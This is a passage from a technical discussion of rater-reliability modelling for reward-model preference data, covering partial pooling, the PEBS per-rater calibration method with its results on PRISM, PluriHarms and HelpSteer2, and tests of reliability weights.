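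MultiPref does identify its raters, and RGPO estimated their average reliability at 0.65. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated reliability on the same dataset and found that most raters scored close to 1, with a smaller group well below. RGPO's score includes how well raters recognize ties, while RE-PO's measures how well their choices match the preferences of the model in training, starting from a prior that favors high reliability. A cutoff such as 0.7 would therefore remove many raters under RGPO and few under RE-PO.

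### Partial pooling for raters with few labels

Some MultiPref raters had a reliability below 0.4. Huang and colleagues found that this was mainly because they had labeled very few pairs, which made their estimates unstable. Partial pooling would reduce this problem. Its formula is:

pooled estimate = ω_j × (rater j's own estimate) + (1 − ω_j) × (group average)

ω_j = τ² / (τ² + V_j)

Here τ² is the variance of true accuracy across raters, and V_j is the variance due to chance in rater j's estimated accuracy. Suppose true accuracies average 0.65 with a standard deviation of 0.10, so τ² = 0.01. A rater who gets 2 out of 5 test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 0.40 and V_j = 0.4 × 0.6 / 5 = 0.048. This gives ω_j = 0.17 and a pooled estimate of 0.61. A rater who gets 200 out of 500 right has ω_j = 0.95 and a pooled estimate of 0.41.

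Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied this formula to people's use of a rating scale. PEBS stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts with an ordinary reward model and converts the model's score, r, into the score that a particular rater would give:

predicted rating = a_j r + b_j

The offset, b_j, is higher for people who give generous marks, and the slope, a_j, is larger for people who spread their marks widely. Kelling and colleagues' model of bird checklists similarly gives each observer a random intercept and slope. Raj estimates a line for each rater and then pools the slopes and offsets separately, without retraining the reward model.

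Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM users who had scored at least six responses from 0 to 100. Typical prediction error, measured as the square root of the average squared error, was:

| Method | Error, in points |
|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with partial pooling (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with fitting a single line to all raters. Most of the reduction came from treating raters separately, and the rest came from partial pooling. The method improved predictions for about 72% of raters and worsened them for the others. Raj warns that pooling can hide a real minority view when its holders have given few ratings. PEBS did worse than the single line with only three ratings per person and began to do better at about five.

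When Raj tested it on whole conversations that the calibration had not used, the gain fell to 5.88%. P-GenRM, a method that groups users by learned preferences, gained 8.13% on the same test but needs extra computation for each prediction.

### Why pair accuracy did not change

PEBS chose the preferred response in 68.34% of pairs, exactly as often as the model with one line for everyone. The reason is that a rater's offset cancels when they compare two responses:

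(a_j r_A + b_j) − (a_j r_B + b_j) = a_j(r_A − r_B)

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. A generous rater with a slope of 10 and an offset of 60 would mark them 75 and 65. A strict rater with the same slope and an offset of 40 would mark them 55 and 45. Both put A ahead by 10 points. A different positive slope would change the size of the gap but not the order. In the Bradley-Terry formula, the slope scales the difference between the two scores, as β_j does.

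Raj also shuffled the reward scores so that they no longer matched the responses. The gain from pooling offsets remained, because an analyst can learn that someone gives high marks without knowing what they are marking. Only the gain from pooling slopes required scores that matched the responses. On PRISM, pooling offsets alone reduced error by 7.46%, and pooling slopes too added 1.04 percentage points to that reduction. Most of the improvement therefore comes from predicting how generous each person is, which has no effect on a choice between two responses.

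Offsets matter when a developer compares marks from different people. If a generous rater gives a mediocre answer 75 and a strict rater gives a good answer 55, the raw marks put the answers in the wrong order. PEBS suits such datasets, and it reduced error by 9.66% on the harm scores in PluriHarms. On MultiPref, where people compared responses on a short scale, the actual gain was 0.47%, against a forecast of 17.96% based on the method's assumptions.

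Two results that Raj reports on preference pairs seem more promising. The log loss, which depends on both the size and direction of the gap, fell by 5.7% on held-out pairs, although the median change was near zero. If each pair came from one rater, only the slopes can have caused the drop.

In the other test, Raj relabeled preference pairs using the corrected scores, then trained new language models on the relabeled pairs. Accuracy on pairs from new users rose by 8.8 percentage points for a Llama model and 12.9 for a Mistral model. But a positive slope doesn't change which of two responses scores higher for a given rater. If the relabeling followed that order, the uncorrected reward model would have produced the same labels, and the improvement would have come from replacing human labels with the reward model's, not from calibrating raters.

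### Where PEBS failed on other models

On PRISM and PluriHarms, PEBS reduced error with three reward models, including one based on Llama. Raj found failures in a separate test on HelpSteer2, which scores each response on five qualities, such as coherence and verbosity. The test treated these qualities as if they were five raters. The table shows the change in accuracy for coherence, where a negative number means the error increased.

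| Base model | Trained to predict coherence | Trained to predict verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium-14B | +42% | +43% |
| Mistral-Small-22B | +20%, not clearly different from zero | +42% |
| Yi-1.5-34B | −110% | +43% |
| Llama-3-8B | −171% | +43% |

A change of −171% means the error was 2.7 times as large as before. The two models that failed gave nearly the same coherence score to every response. A line fitted to such similar scores has an unstable slope, which is one plausible cause of the failure, although Raj does not claim to have established it. When the same models trained on verbosity instead, their coherence results improved but their verbosity results got worse.

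The five "raters" were qualities, not people, so calibrating human raters might still work on Llama or Yi. Given these failures, though, a developer should check how widely a reward model's scores vary before fitting a slope for each person.

### Weights that made no difference

Many preference datasets have too few overlapping ratings to estimate rater accuracy, so a developer might look for other signals of reliability. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tested more than ten such signals as weights for individual comparisons on six preference datasets. The best signal was the rater's English proficiency for PRISM, and language or fatigue for a set of 98,000 Arena votes.

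On four of the datasets, the best signal changed the average log loss by no more than 0.0002. For comparison, guessing on every pair gives a loss of 0.693. On the other two, UltraFeedback and an older set of Arena votes, weighting made predictions worse.

These tests did not use accuracies from a Dawid-Skene model or a rater term in the likelihood, so either could still help on the same data. But the results show a plausible sign of rater quality may be useless as a weight. If fluent and less fluent English speakers both choose A 65% of the time, weighting by fluency leaves A's share at 65% and only reduces the effective sample size.
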